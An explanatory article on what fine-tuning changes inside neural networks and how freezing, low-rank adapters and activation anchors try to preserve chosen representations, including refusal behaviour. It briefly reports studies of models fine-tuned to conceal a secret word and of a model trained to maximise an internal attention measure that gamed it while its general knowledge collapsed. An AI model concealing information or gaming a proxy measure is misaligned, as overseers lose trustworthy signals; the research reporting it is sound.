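# Choosing which internal representations fine-tuning may change and which it must preserve

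## What does fine-tuning change inside a model?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network on a new and usually much narrower set of examples. Companies and researchers use it to make a general language model answer in a fixed format, solve school mathematics or refuse harmful requests. The training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit the new examples, but it also alters internal representations that didn't need to change to fit them. Several families of methods try to limit this by keeping some representations fixed and letting others change. They all rely on the same small amount of geometry and on an account of what unrestricted fine-tuning alters.

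### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Its *weights* are numbers learned during training and stored in large tables (matrices). They stay the same for every input. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes for each input.

For every token the model carries a vector, an ordered list of numbers, through a stack of layers. A layer takes the vector h as input, computes something from it and adds the result back on:

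h′ = h + F(h)

F has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part processes each token's vector on its own. The running total is called the *residual stream*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a communication channel, since layers add to the vector without replacing it, and an early contribution can persist across many layers. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by one more matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A standard function then turns the scores into probabilities, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

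A layer's activation for an input, also called its *representation* of the input, is the vector in the residual stream after that layer. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which changes the activations. Changing an early layer's weights can affect the activations of every later layer, because each layer adds its output to the stream that later layers take as input.

### Directions, projections and low-rank updates

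Real activations have a thousand entries or more, but a two-entry activation, h = (2, 1), is enough to show the geometry. A *direction* is a vector of length one, such as u = (0.6, 0.8). The *dot product* multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so here u·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. It measures how far h extends along u. Networks also use dot products to extract quantities from activations. Multiplying h by a weight matrix takes the dot product of h with each row, so each row reads out one direction.

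*Projection* splits h into the part along u, which is 2u = (1.2, 1.6), and the remainder (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with u is zero. The matrices P = uuᵀ and I − P, called *projectors*, compute the first and second parts respectively, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. A *subspace* is the set of all vectors that one can build by scaling and adding chosen directions. In this example, u alone gives a line, and u with any direction not parallel to it gives the whole plane.

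The *singular value decomposition* (SVD) expresses any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, each with an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) stretches the horizontal axis threefold and leaves the vertical axis unchanged, so its strengths are 3 and 1. The squared strengths are 9 and 1, so the first piece accounts for 90% of their total. A matrix's rank is the number of pieces with non-zero strength.

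A *low-rank adapter* (LoRA) reduces the number of parameters that fine-tuning trains. It freezes the original matrix W and trains two small matrices, B and A, whose product ΔW = BA is added to W. At rank 1, A is a single row, such as (0.6, 0.8), and B is a single column, such as (1, 0). For the input (2, 1), A gives 2 and B turns that into the output change (2, 0). For the input (0.8, −0.6), A gives 0, so the output doesn't change. On a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, a rank-8 adapter trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The rank limits how many directions the update can use, but not which ones.

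### Why the gradient does not spare what the task does not test

Training minimises a *loss*, a number that is high when the model gives the desired output a low probability. The gradient of the loss is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with fresh examples. The loss does not depend on abilities that are irrelevant to the training examples, so the gradient has no term for preserving them.

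Fine-tuning also does nothing to prevent accidental damage. Suppose a matrix W receives the activation k during one training example. The gradient step is ΔW = −ηgkᵀ, where η is the step size and g is the gradient at the matrix's output. For any other input q, this step changes the output by −ηg(k·q). If k = (1, 0), the output for q = (0, 1) stays the same, but the output for q = (0.6, 0.8) changes by 60% as much as the output for k, even though no training example called for that change.

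Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues found this pattern in factual knowledge in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They taught a language model 10,000 invented facts that placed made-up towns in real countries, and varied how closely the towns' names resembled those of real cities. On their account, learning that "Bergadena" is in Greece pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the dot product of the two names' representations. They measured this overlap before training as a cosine, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one. When the names were random identifiers, their average cosine with real cities was 0.45, and accuracy on facts the model already had fell 2.1 points from its peak. At cosines of 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71, it fell 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points. With a million invented facts, the loss was 39 points for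 name-like towns and at most 4 for random identifiers. The account predicts the order of these results but not their size, since random identifiers caused little forgetting despite their substantial overlap with real cities.

Fine-tuning can also slowly degrade representations that don't overlap with the new material. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the dropped rules, but their representations of those rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude more steps before decaying. Luo and colleagues hypothesise that the average gradient neither harms nor preserves these unused representations, and that the random part of each update degrades them. At learning rate η, a steady push moves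 a weight by about ηt in t steps, while random pushes move it by about η√t. The time to reach a given displacement should therefore scale as 1/η under a steady push and 1/η² under random ones. In the experiments, the time for behaviour to change scaled as 1/η, and the time for representations to decay scaled as 1/η². The decay also continued as before when they altered the loss to remove the steady push. In a small model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone, French output likewise vanished well before the representations of French degraded.

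### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many researchers think that models store meaning in directions. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction w, and an activation is approximately a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

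A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small trained networks can represent more than m features in such a space. In one example, a network had two dimensions for five features. When all the features were present most of the time, it kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions by letting their directions overlap is called *superposition*. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks, but if a layer in any network represents more features than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap.

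*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an even smaller example, with three feature directions of length one in a plane, at 120° to one another. Each pair has a dot product of −½. If only the first feature is present, at strength 2, the three read-outs are 2, −1 and −1. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then recovers the features exactly. If all three features are present at equal strength, the vectors cancel and the activation is the same as when no feature is present. No rearrangement removes the overlap, because for n directions of length one in m dimensions, the squared dot products over all ordered pairs of distinct directions sum to at least n(n − m)/m. Here that minimum is 1.5, which this arrangement meets.

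In the same example, suppose the second feature is present at strength 0.4 and a fine-tuning update adds the first feature's direction, at strength 1, to the activation. The second read-out drops by ½, to −0.1, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The update was meant only to add one feature, but it also switched off another. This is *entanglement*, and it limits any method that works feature by feature.

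To find the features of a real model, researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), on its activations. The encoder takes an activation x and computes c = ReLU(Mx + b), where M has one row for each of many thousands of candidate features and b is a set of offsets. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Mᵀc, a weighted sum of the rows of M, which are the dictionary directions. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of c, so that only a few entries, or *latents*, are active for any input. With the three directions above as the dictionary and no offsets, the activation 2w₁ encodes to (2, 0, 0) and decodes back to 2w₁. Many SAEs use separate matrices for encoding and decoding, and some keep only the k largest latents or apply a learned threshold to each. Researchers can often name a latent by looking at the texts that activate it, but these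 names call for some caution. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### Where activations drift, and in how many directions

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) used SAEs to measure *drift*, the difference between the fine-tuned and the original model's activations on the same inputs. Chopra fine-tuned all the weights of four separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers, each on a different task. The four tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The first three runs used 2,000 examples each and the last only 50. The table gives the values at the end of training for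 an early and a late layer. Its last column, computed from an SVD of the drift, gives the share of the variation that lies along the strongest direction.

| Fine-tuning task | Cosine of activations, layer 7 / 22 | Cosine of SAE latents, layer 7 / 22 | Share of strongest drift direction, layer 7 / 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 / 0.960 | 0.874 / 0.557 | 79% / 33% |
| GSM8K | 0.996 / 0.968 | 0.894 / 0.708 | 68% / 17% |
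| WildJailbreak | 0.998 / 0.980 | 0.898 / 0.707 | 89% / 20% |
| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.976 | 0.949 / 0.873 | 75% / 18% |

The cosines in the first column understate the drift, even though they are close to one. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 differ by a vector 28% as long as either of them. The latent measure overstates the drift, because a small shift across a threshold turns a latent on or off. Both columns show more drift in the late layer than in the early one. The last column is more directly relevant to protection. At layer 7, most of the variation in the drift lay along one direction, whereas at layer 22 it was spread over many. Chopra subtracted the average drift before the SVD, so these shares leave out any shift common to all tokens.

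Chopra also tested which features the drift affects by shifting the original activations along the drift directions and recording which latents switched on or off. After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, a task that involves no code, four of the ten affected features at layer 22 (40%) were features for computer code, but ten is a small sample. The evidence that safety training acts unusually early is weaker still. That claim is based on finding 30 affected features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The method took ten features for each direction it flagged, so these counts only show that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By both cosine measures, the safety model drifted more at layer 22 than at layer 7, as the other models did.

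The largest directions were also stable in other measurements. *ZO-Act* (2026) reports that the dominant activation direction barely moved in a Llama-3-8B model after full fine-tuning on a single task, and *CERSA* (2026) reports the same for the leading directions of the weights in an image model. But *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports large changes in the image model CLIP. After standard fine-tuning, only 19% of the original SAE features remained, and the original SAE reconstructed the new activations worse than a constant guess would have.

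Chopra measured drift on held-out examples of the task itself, where some change is intended. Drift on unrelated inputs is more informative. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) compared 80 LoRA-tuned models, each trained to conceal a secret word, with their four original models. On a scale where 1 is the typical spread between neutral prompts in the original model, median drift ranged from 0.26 to 0.72 on prompts about the word game and from 0.09 to 0.18 on neutral prompts. Most of the change was therefore limited to the task, but some of it also affected unrelated prompts.

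Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can leave traces of that topic in a model's activations on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 random web passages. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, that average translated into words like "culinary". They then replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along this direction with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning texts got worse in all three models tested, while predictions on unrelated text improved in two and the result for the third was unclear. The constant shift helped with the task because every training example shared a topic, and no example penalised the shift elsewhere. Broad chat training left little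 or no such trace, so the effect seems specific to narrow data.

Fine-tuning has to change something inside the model, because a model with the same activations on every input and the same final read-out would give the same answers as before. Any change the task doesn't require is a possible side effect, which may be harmless if no later computation depends on it, or may remove an ability that nobody was testing. A method that aims to prevent this must specify a *protected set* of directions, features or layers that fine-tuning should leave unchanged, and still leave enough room outside it to learn the task. Superposition puts these two requirements in conflict. In the plane with three features, for example, protecting any two leaves no direction free.

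## What does it mean to preserve a representation?

Preserving a protected set of representations can mean keeping any of at least five things unchanged: the weights, a layer's output on chosen inputs, the value of one feature, the geometric relationships among activations or neurons, or how later layers use a feature. A method can preserve any one of these while another changes, which can be shown with a layer that has only two inputs and two outputs.

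### Five things that can stay the same

A layer that computes y = Wh with original weights W₀ = I maps the input h = (1, 0) to the output (1, 0). Freezing W doesn't preserve this output, because earlier layers supply h. If fine-tuning an earlier layer changes h from (1, 0) to (0.87, −0.5), the frozen layer's output also changes to (0.87, −0.5).

Weights can also change without any effect on the output. Doubling every weight into a ReLU neuron and halving every weight out of it gives the same result for every input. Distance from the original weights is therefore a poor measure of whether a network's function has been preserved, and penalising that distance can change which solution training reaches. In *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) study the set of all weight settings that give the same outputs on the training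 data. Moving within this set doesn't affect the training loss, but it can drastically change predictions on other inputs. They prove that in wide networks whose features change during training, a penalty on squared distance from the starting weights pushes the weights along this set, away from the solution that training alone would reach. This shift does not vanish as the penalty's strength shrinks to zero.

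Preserving the output on chosen inputs is a weaker condition than preserving the weights. Let ΔW have rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), so that the update depends only on the second coordinate. It leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged but changes the output for (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (2, 1). Because the layer is linear, preserving the outputs for the chosen inputs also preserves them for all linear combinations of those inputs, but does not guarantee it for any others.

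Preserving the value of one feature constrains the activation even less. If the first coordinate encodes the feature, an activation can move from (1, 0) to (1, 5) and the feature's value is still 1, although the cosine between the old and new activations is only 0.20.

A representation's geometry can stay the same even when all its individual values change. A 30-degree clockwise rotation gives W the rows (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87), one for each neuron. The rows still have length one and are still perpendicular, and the dot product between the outputs for any two inputs stays the same. But the output for (1, 0) changes from (1, 0) to (0.87, −0.5), so a later layer that reads either coordinate gets a different value.

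Finally, suppose the next layer reads the feature through the vector r = (1, 0). If fine-tuning changes r to (0, 1), the read-out falls from 1 to 0, even though the activation and the feature's value stay the same. Conversely, if the next layer undoes the rotation, nothing downstream changes.

In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) built a theory of forgetting on this difference between how a network encodes a feature and how later computations read it. They trained a toy model with 80 features in 20 dimensions on five tasks in sequence. When the tasks used the same features in the same way, accuracy on earlier tasks still fell by 21% of its original value. CKA, a measure of geometry defined below, stayed high, and linear probes could still recover almost all of the old answers. The vectors encoding the features had become about 44% longer, so the old read-outs,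 fitted to the shorter vectors, returned the wrong values. When the tasks used the same features in opposite ways, the vectors also grew, but probe accuracy fell by 16%. The features had shifted relative to one another, and adjusting the read-outs could no longer fully separate them.

It is less clear how often mismatched read-outs explain forgetting in practical networks. Masip and colleagues also trained an image transformer on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes in sequence, then rebuilt the old read-outs from the current feature directions. This restored accuracy for the first pair but helped only marginally with the others. The main problem there seemed to be that the features themselves had faded.

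### Measuring geometry and features

For real layers, researchers need summary measures. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), compares geometry. One runs the same inputs through both models, writes the activations as the rows of two matrices X and Y, and subtracts the mean from each column. The linear version is then

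CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This equals the cosine between two tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which list the dot product of every pair of inputs' activations in each model. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives its exact invariances: rotating all the activations together, or multiplying them all by one number, leaves CKA unchanged. The 30-degree rotation above therefore scores a perfect 1.

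CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose four inputs have the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0.3) and (0, −0.3), and fine-tuning sets the second coordinate to zero. This erases one of the two features, yet the CKA between the original and fine-tuned activations is 0.996. CKA can also be too low. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can suppress CKA between otherwise identical representations, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can tend to zero for pairs of networks that compute the same function. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the usual estimator also inflates scores on small samples.

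The other two measures use a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) compares its reconstruction x̂ of each activation x with a constant guess, the mean activation x̄:

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean. On a fine-tuned model, FVU measures how well the original dictionary still fits. Unlike CKA, it is sensitive to rotation. A dictionary whose only direction is (1, 0) can reconstruct the activation (2, 0) exactly, but it reconstructs (0, 2) as (0, 0). FVU can therefore be high when information has moved to new directions without disappearing.

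*Feature overlap* is the average share of active latents that the two models have in common on the same input. It does not depend on how strongly each latent is active.

Morelli and colleagues applied all three measures to CLIP's image representations after fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Their SAE had 2,048 latents and kept the 16 largest for each image.

| Model | CKA with original | FVU of original SAE | Feature overlap |
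|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Penalty on activation change | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| SAE-FT, a penalty based on SAE features | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

Full fine-tuning did badly on every measure. Its CKA of 0.40 means that a rotation alone can't explain the high FVU. The averaged model again shows that weights and geometry are only loosely connected. It lies halfway between the original and fine-tuned models in weight space, but its CKA is 0.83 with the original and 0.59 with the fine-tuned model.

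The most informative case is the plain penalty, which applies to the squared change in each image's final activation. The geometry was intact as measured by CKA, and the original SAE fitted the new activations almost as well as the old ones. Yet a third of the active features, about five of the 16 per image, had been replaced. This count treats overlap as the share of original features preserved, as Morelli and colleagues do. But their written definition divides by the "overall" number of active features, and if that includes features active in either model, only about three of the 16 were replaced.

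As in Chopra's measurements, some of these changes may be trivial, because a tiny shift can swap the last feature that the SAE keeps for the first one it drops. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured this effect without fine-tuning, by paraphrasing the input text to GPT-2. In their smallest SAE, features active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs stayed active after a paraphrase only 65% of the time, compared with 99.8% for features active on at least half of inputs. In a larger SAE, 94% of the active features nearest the cutoff dropped out, but only 0.6% of those farthest from it. An overlap of 0.67 could therefore reflect serious changes to a few strong features or a reshuffle of weak ones. Weighting each feature by its strength would help distinguish the two.

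### Where a layer's drift comes from

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, divide the drift in a layer's output into a part from its weights and a part from its input. Let the layer compute y = f(Wh), where f acts on each entry separately. Fine-tuning changes the weights from W₀ to W₀ + ΔW and the input from h₀ to h₀ + Δh. Before f, the output changes by exactly

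(W₀ + ΔW)(h₀ + Δh) − W₀h₀ = W₀Δh + ΔWh₀ + ΔWΔh

If both changes are small, their product ΔWΔh is much smaller still, and one can drop it. A small change before f becomes a change after f when multiplied by the slope f′, which gives

Δy ≈ f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔWh₀)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Peng and colleagues argue from this formula that neither kind of constraint is enough alone. Constraining the weights removes ΔWh₀ but leaves W₀Δh, and constraining the activations does the reverse. Their method for preserving refusals of harmful requests accordingly combines the two.

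The argument's mistake is to treat the two terms as independent sources of drift. For a given text and fixed token embeddings, a layer's input can change only if fine-tuning changed the weights of an earlier layer. Suppose every weight matrix satisfies ΔWh₀ = 0 for the original activations h₀ of the chosen inputs. The first layer receives the same input as before and produces the same output, so the second layer does too, and so on through the last layer. In this case, a constraint on weights alone preserves every activation on those inputs exactly.

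The gap in weight-only protection must therefore come from layers without a constraint, from projections that only approximately remove the update's effect, or from inputs outside the calibration set. Peng and colleagues' method has all three weaknesses. Its projector constrains only the output matrix of a layer's feed-forward part, so updates to other matrices can still shift the activations. The projector also permits updates in any direction where the calibration activations are small, even if they aren't zero, and the calibration set contains only a finite number of harmful prompts.

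Activation constraints have similar gaps. An anchor that held every layer's activations exactly in place would also fix the layers' outputs on the reference inputs, since each layer's output goes into the next layer's input. In practice, the anchor is a soft penalty at certain layers. Peng and colleagues are right that it guarantees nothing for other prompts, where the altered weights may act quite differently. The practical reason to combine constraints is that each may catch some of the drift that the other misses. This fits their experiments, in which either constraint alone lowered the rate of harmful answers below that of most competing methods, and the two together lowered it further.

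An update that was safe on the original activations can begin to interfere once those activations drift, and the formula misses this effect because it drops the term ΔWΔh. In the earlier example, where the update reads only the second coordinate and f leaves its input unchanged, the update has no effect on the original activation (1, 0). If drift in an earlier layer moves that activation to (1, 1), the output changes by (1, 1), but the formula predicts (0, 1). The missing (1, 0) is ΔWΔh, which is as large as the change the formula includes.

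A large ΔW or Δh also doesn't necessarily mean that the output has changed. Peng and colleagues support their claim with an upper bound on drift that grows with the sizes of both, but the actual drift can be far below that bound. If an earlier layer rotates the activation by 30 degrees and this layer rotates it back, ΔW and Δh are both large but the output is unchanged.

### When internal measures and behaviour come apart

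*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared possible predictors of forgetting across models trained by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning. The size of the weight changes, their sparsity and the rank of the gradients did not consistently track forgetting. An output measure, the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' answers on the new task, predicted it much better. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and a curve fitted to it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in language models. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, and found that a larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting.

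He and Hu (2026), in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, tested what happens when training optimises an internal measure directly. They studied in-context learning, which is learning a task from examples in the prompt. Their internal measure was the distance between the last token's attention pattern when the examples had correct labels and its pattern when the labels were shuffled. Each pattern is a set of weights over the prompt's tokens that sum to one, so the distance can't exceed √2, about 1.414. Their behavioural measure was the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of prompt.

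He and Hu fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for 5,000 steps with an added reward for a larger attention distance. The distance rose from 0.516 in the original model to 1.413, almost the maximum, while the accuracy gap ended at −0.010. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 0.371 early in training to 0.279, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. The model had learned to concentrate its attention on different tokens for the two prompts, but those tokens were often not useful. The token with the most attention was a label 58% of the time in the original model and 26% of the time by the end of training.

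The MMLU result is stronger evidence of damage than the accuracy gap. Three models that He and Hu fine-tuned without the reward also had gaps near zero on the same questions, between 0.005 and 0.035, so the reward can't have caused the small gap. In a separate test with arbitrary labels, the model trained with the reward had the largest gap, 0.352, against 0.306 for the original. It could still learn from examples in that test, even though its general knowledge had declined.

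Ordinary full fine-tuning, without the reward, is closer to the case a preservation method has to handle. It left the attention distance almost unchanged, at 0.500, and MMLU accuracy at 0.375. But the gap on the arbitrary-label test fell from 0.306 to 0.188. The confidence intervals overlap slightly and this was mostly a single-run experiment, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the drop is real, the model lost over a third of its measured ability to learn from the examples, while the attention distance changed by only 3%.

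## What happens when whole layers or whole activations are held fixed?

The coarsest methods protect everything in a given layer. Freezing keeps the weights fixed, while anchoring penalises any change in the activations. Neither requires knowing which features matter, but both also restrict harmless changes. Another option is to freeze every weight and learn small edits to the activations.

### Freezing layers and training the head first

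Freezing the token embeddings and the first k layers keeps layer k's output exactly the same for every input. This hard constraint needs no calibration inputs. It doesn't protect the activations of later layers, however, and of the two layers Chopra measured, the later one drifted more. The extreme case is *linear probing*, which freezes everything except a final linear layer, the *head*, so training can only recombine features the model already has.

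In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared probing with full fine-tuning on pretrained image models. They trained on six datasets and tested both methods on images like the training ones and on ten sets of shifted images. For example, a model trained on sketches had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. The table gives average accuracies.

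| Method | Similar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning all the weights improved performance on images like the training images but reduced it on other images. Kumar and colleagues attribute the reduction to the head. A new classification task needs a new head, which usually starts with random weights. Its early outputs are wrong even if the features are good, and training reduces these errors by changing the features as well as the head.

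A two-layer linear network is enough to show this. Let f(x) = vᵀBx, where the matrix B turns an input x into a few features and the head v combines them into one output. If the correct answer is y, the error is e = vᵀBx − y. One gradient step on the squared error changes the two layers by

ΔB = −2ηe·vxᵀ and Δv = −2ηe·Bx

where η is the step size. With a random head, e is usually large, so B changes even if it was already perfect. The step moves features along the random head and, like any gradient step, affects other inputs in proportion to their overlap with x. The features of inputs perpendicular to every training input therefore stay the same. But all inputs share the same head, and training fits that head to the altered features.

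Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂ and the model has a single feature, B = (1, 1), which gives the correct answer when the head is v = 1. The only training input is (1, 0), so only the first entry of B, b₁, can change. Linear probing keeps B fixed, finds v = 1 and gets every input right. Suppose we instead fine-tune both layers, starting from v = 0. With very small steps, v² and b₁² grow by equal amounts, so b₁² = v² + 1 throughout. Training stops when vb₁ = 1, which gives v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The answer for (1, 0) is then correct, but the answer for (0, 1) is 0.79 instead of 1. If v starts at 2, the answer for (0, 1) is 1.82. If v starts at 1, there is no error to correct and nothing changes.

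Stopping early doesn't help. The answer for (0, 1) is correct only when v = 1, but on the path from v = 0, b₁ would be 1.41 at that point, which would make the answer for (1, 0) wrong.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks whose training inputs span only part of the input space. Let φ² = |(v₀ᵀv*)² − (v*ᵀv*)²|, where v₀ is the initial head and v* is the ideal one. Throughout fine-tuning, the error on shifted inputs exceeds a lower bound that grows with φ. The bound weakens as the pretrained features get worse and can become negative, which makes it uninformative. If the features are perfect, linear probing brings the error to zero and subsequent fine-tuning keeps it there. Kumar and colleagues do not prove a comparable result for imperfect features.

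Kumar and colleagues' measurements on a real network support the part of the theory about the head. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average, but by only 0.0011 when probing came first. The evidence for uneven distortion is weaker. The features of shifted images moved by 0.0167, or 89% as far as those of familiar images, whereas in the linear network the features of perpendicular inputs don't move at all. Real shifted images probably overlap heavily with the training images. Early stopping failed in practice too. Even when they chose the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the shifted images, fine-tuning reached 61.3% and probing 67.1%.

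Freezing can lower accuracy when the features don't suit the task. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, probing scored 91.8% and full fine-tuning scored 97.3%. On satellite images, probing scored 49.1% and full fine-tuning 56.5%, while probing before fine-tuning reached only 51.8%. The problem with the random head matters less in ordinary language-model fine-tuning, which usually keeps the pretrained output layer, than when someone attaches a new output, such as a classifier or a robot controller.

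### Anchoring whole activations

Probing first makes the initial gradients smaller, but it doesn't constrain later updates. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, tested how well it protects unrelated abilities. They fine-tuned the image model CLIP on ten classification tasks, one at a time. To measure forgetting on a different task, they trained a new linear classifier on the image encoder's features before and after fine-tuning and compared the accuracies.

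Their own method, LDIFS, adds an anchor to the task loss:

L = L_task + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Φ(xᵢ) − Φ₀(xᵢ)‖²

Here Φ₀(xᵢ) and Φ(xᵢ) are the original and current models' activations for training image xᵢ, each joined into one vector across several layers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Anchoring only the last layer was not effective. Mukhoti and colleagues compared LDIFS with L2SP, an older penalty on the squared distance between the original and current weights. The table averages their results over the ten fine-tuning tasks.

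| Method | Accuracy on the new task | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, head from CLIP's text encoder | 91.9% | −4.4 points |
| Full fine-tuning, head from linear probing | 91.6% | −2.6 points |
| L2SP, head from linear probing | 90.7% | +0.3 points |
| LDIFS, head from linear probing | 91.7% | +0.9 points |

Probing before fine-tuning reduced forgetting on all ten tasks, but more than half of the average loss remained. Both anchors, L2SP and LDIFS, removed the average loss, and LDIFS did so with a smaller drop in accuracy on the new task. On traffic signs, for instance, L2SP reduced that accuracy from 98.5% to 95.0%, while LDIFS reduced it to 97.8%. LDIFS never reduced it by more than 0.8 points on any of the ten tasks. This fits the earlier point that distance between weights is a poor measure of whether a network's function has changed.

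LDIFS is computed only on the fine-tuning images, so it doesn't guarantee that activations for other images will be preserved. But when Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned with LDIFS on satellite images, the activations for everyday photographs and traffic signs also stayed close to their original values.

An anchor on whole activations can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Let δ be the change in an activation and P the projector onto the directions that matter. Then

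‖δ‖² = ‖Pδ‖² + ‖(I − P)δ‖²

and both terms count equally. A shift of length 1 adds the same amount to the loss whether it removes a refusal or moves the activation along a direction that no later layer reads. The anchor also gives weight to features by their size. Suppose one feature has strength 10 and another has strength 0.3, along perpendicular directions. Strengthening the large one by 10% adds 1 to the squared distance, while erasing the small one adds only 0.09. This may be why, in the CLIP experiments of Morelli and colleagues, an activation penalty kept the geometry almost intact while a third of the active SAE features changed.

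### Anchoring the vision-language model inside a robot controller

A robot controller is a harder test, because the model has to learn a new kind of output. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) took a small pretrained model that accepts images and text, called the *backbone*, and attached an action head that outputs arm movements. They trained both parts to copy human demonstrations. Within 10,000 steps of this ordinary training, the backbone lost 94% of its accuracy on questions about images. In a related test on a physical robot with a different backbone, a controller trained to pick up a green mug still picked up the green one in 90% of trials when told to take the pink one.

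Dalal and colleagues' anchor runs a frozen copy of the backbone on the same images and instructions, and penalises the mean squared difference between the two models' activations, averaged over all image and text tokens and all 24 layers. Because they train the backbone through a LoRA adapter, they could compare this anchor with several simpler ways of limiting change. LIBERO-PRO rewords the instructions and swaps or moves the objects in simulated tasks. LIBERO-Plus changes conditions such as lighting, camera angle and the robot's starting position. The table gives success rates.

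| Treatment of the backbone | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 43.1% | 59.9% |
| Standard LoRA, rank 64 | 61.0% | 85.1% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 60.0% | 80.4% |
| Learning rate divided by ten | 55.8% | 71.3% |
| Interpolation with original weights, α = 0.9 | 61.8% | 85.0% |
| Interpolation with original weights, α = 0.75 | 59.0% | 82.5% |
| Weight decay on the adapter | 62.4% | 85.6% |
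| MAPS, a weight-distance penalty that varies by module | 64.9% | 86.3% |
| Activation anchor | 68.1% | 87.3% |

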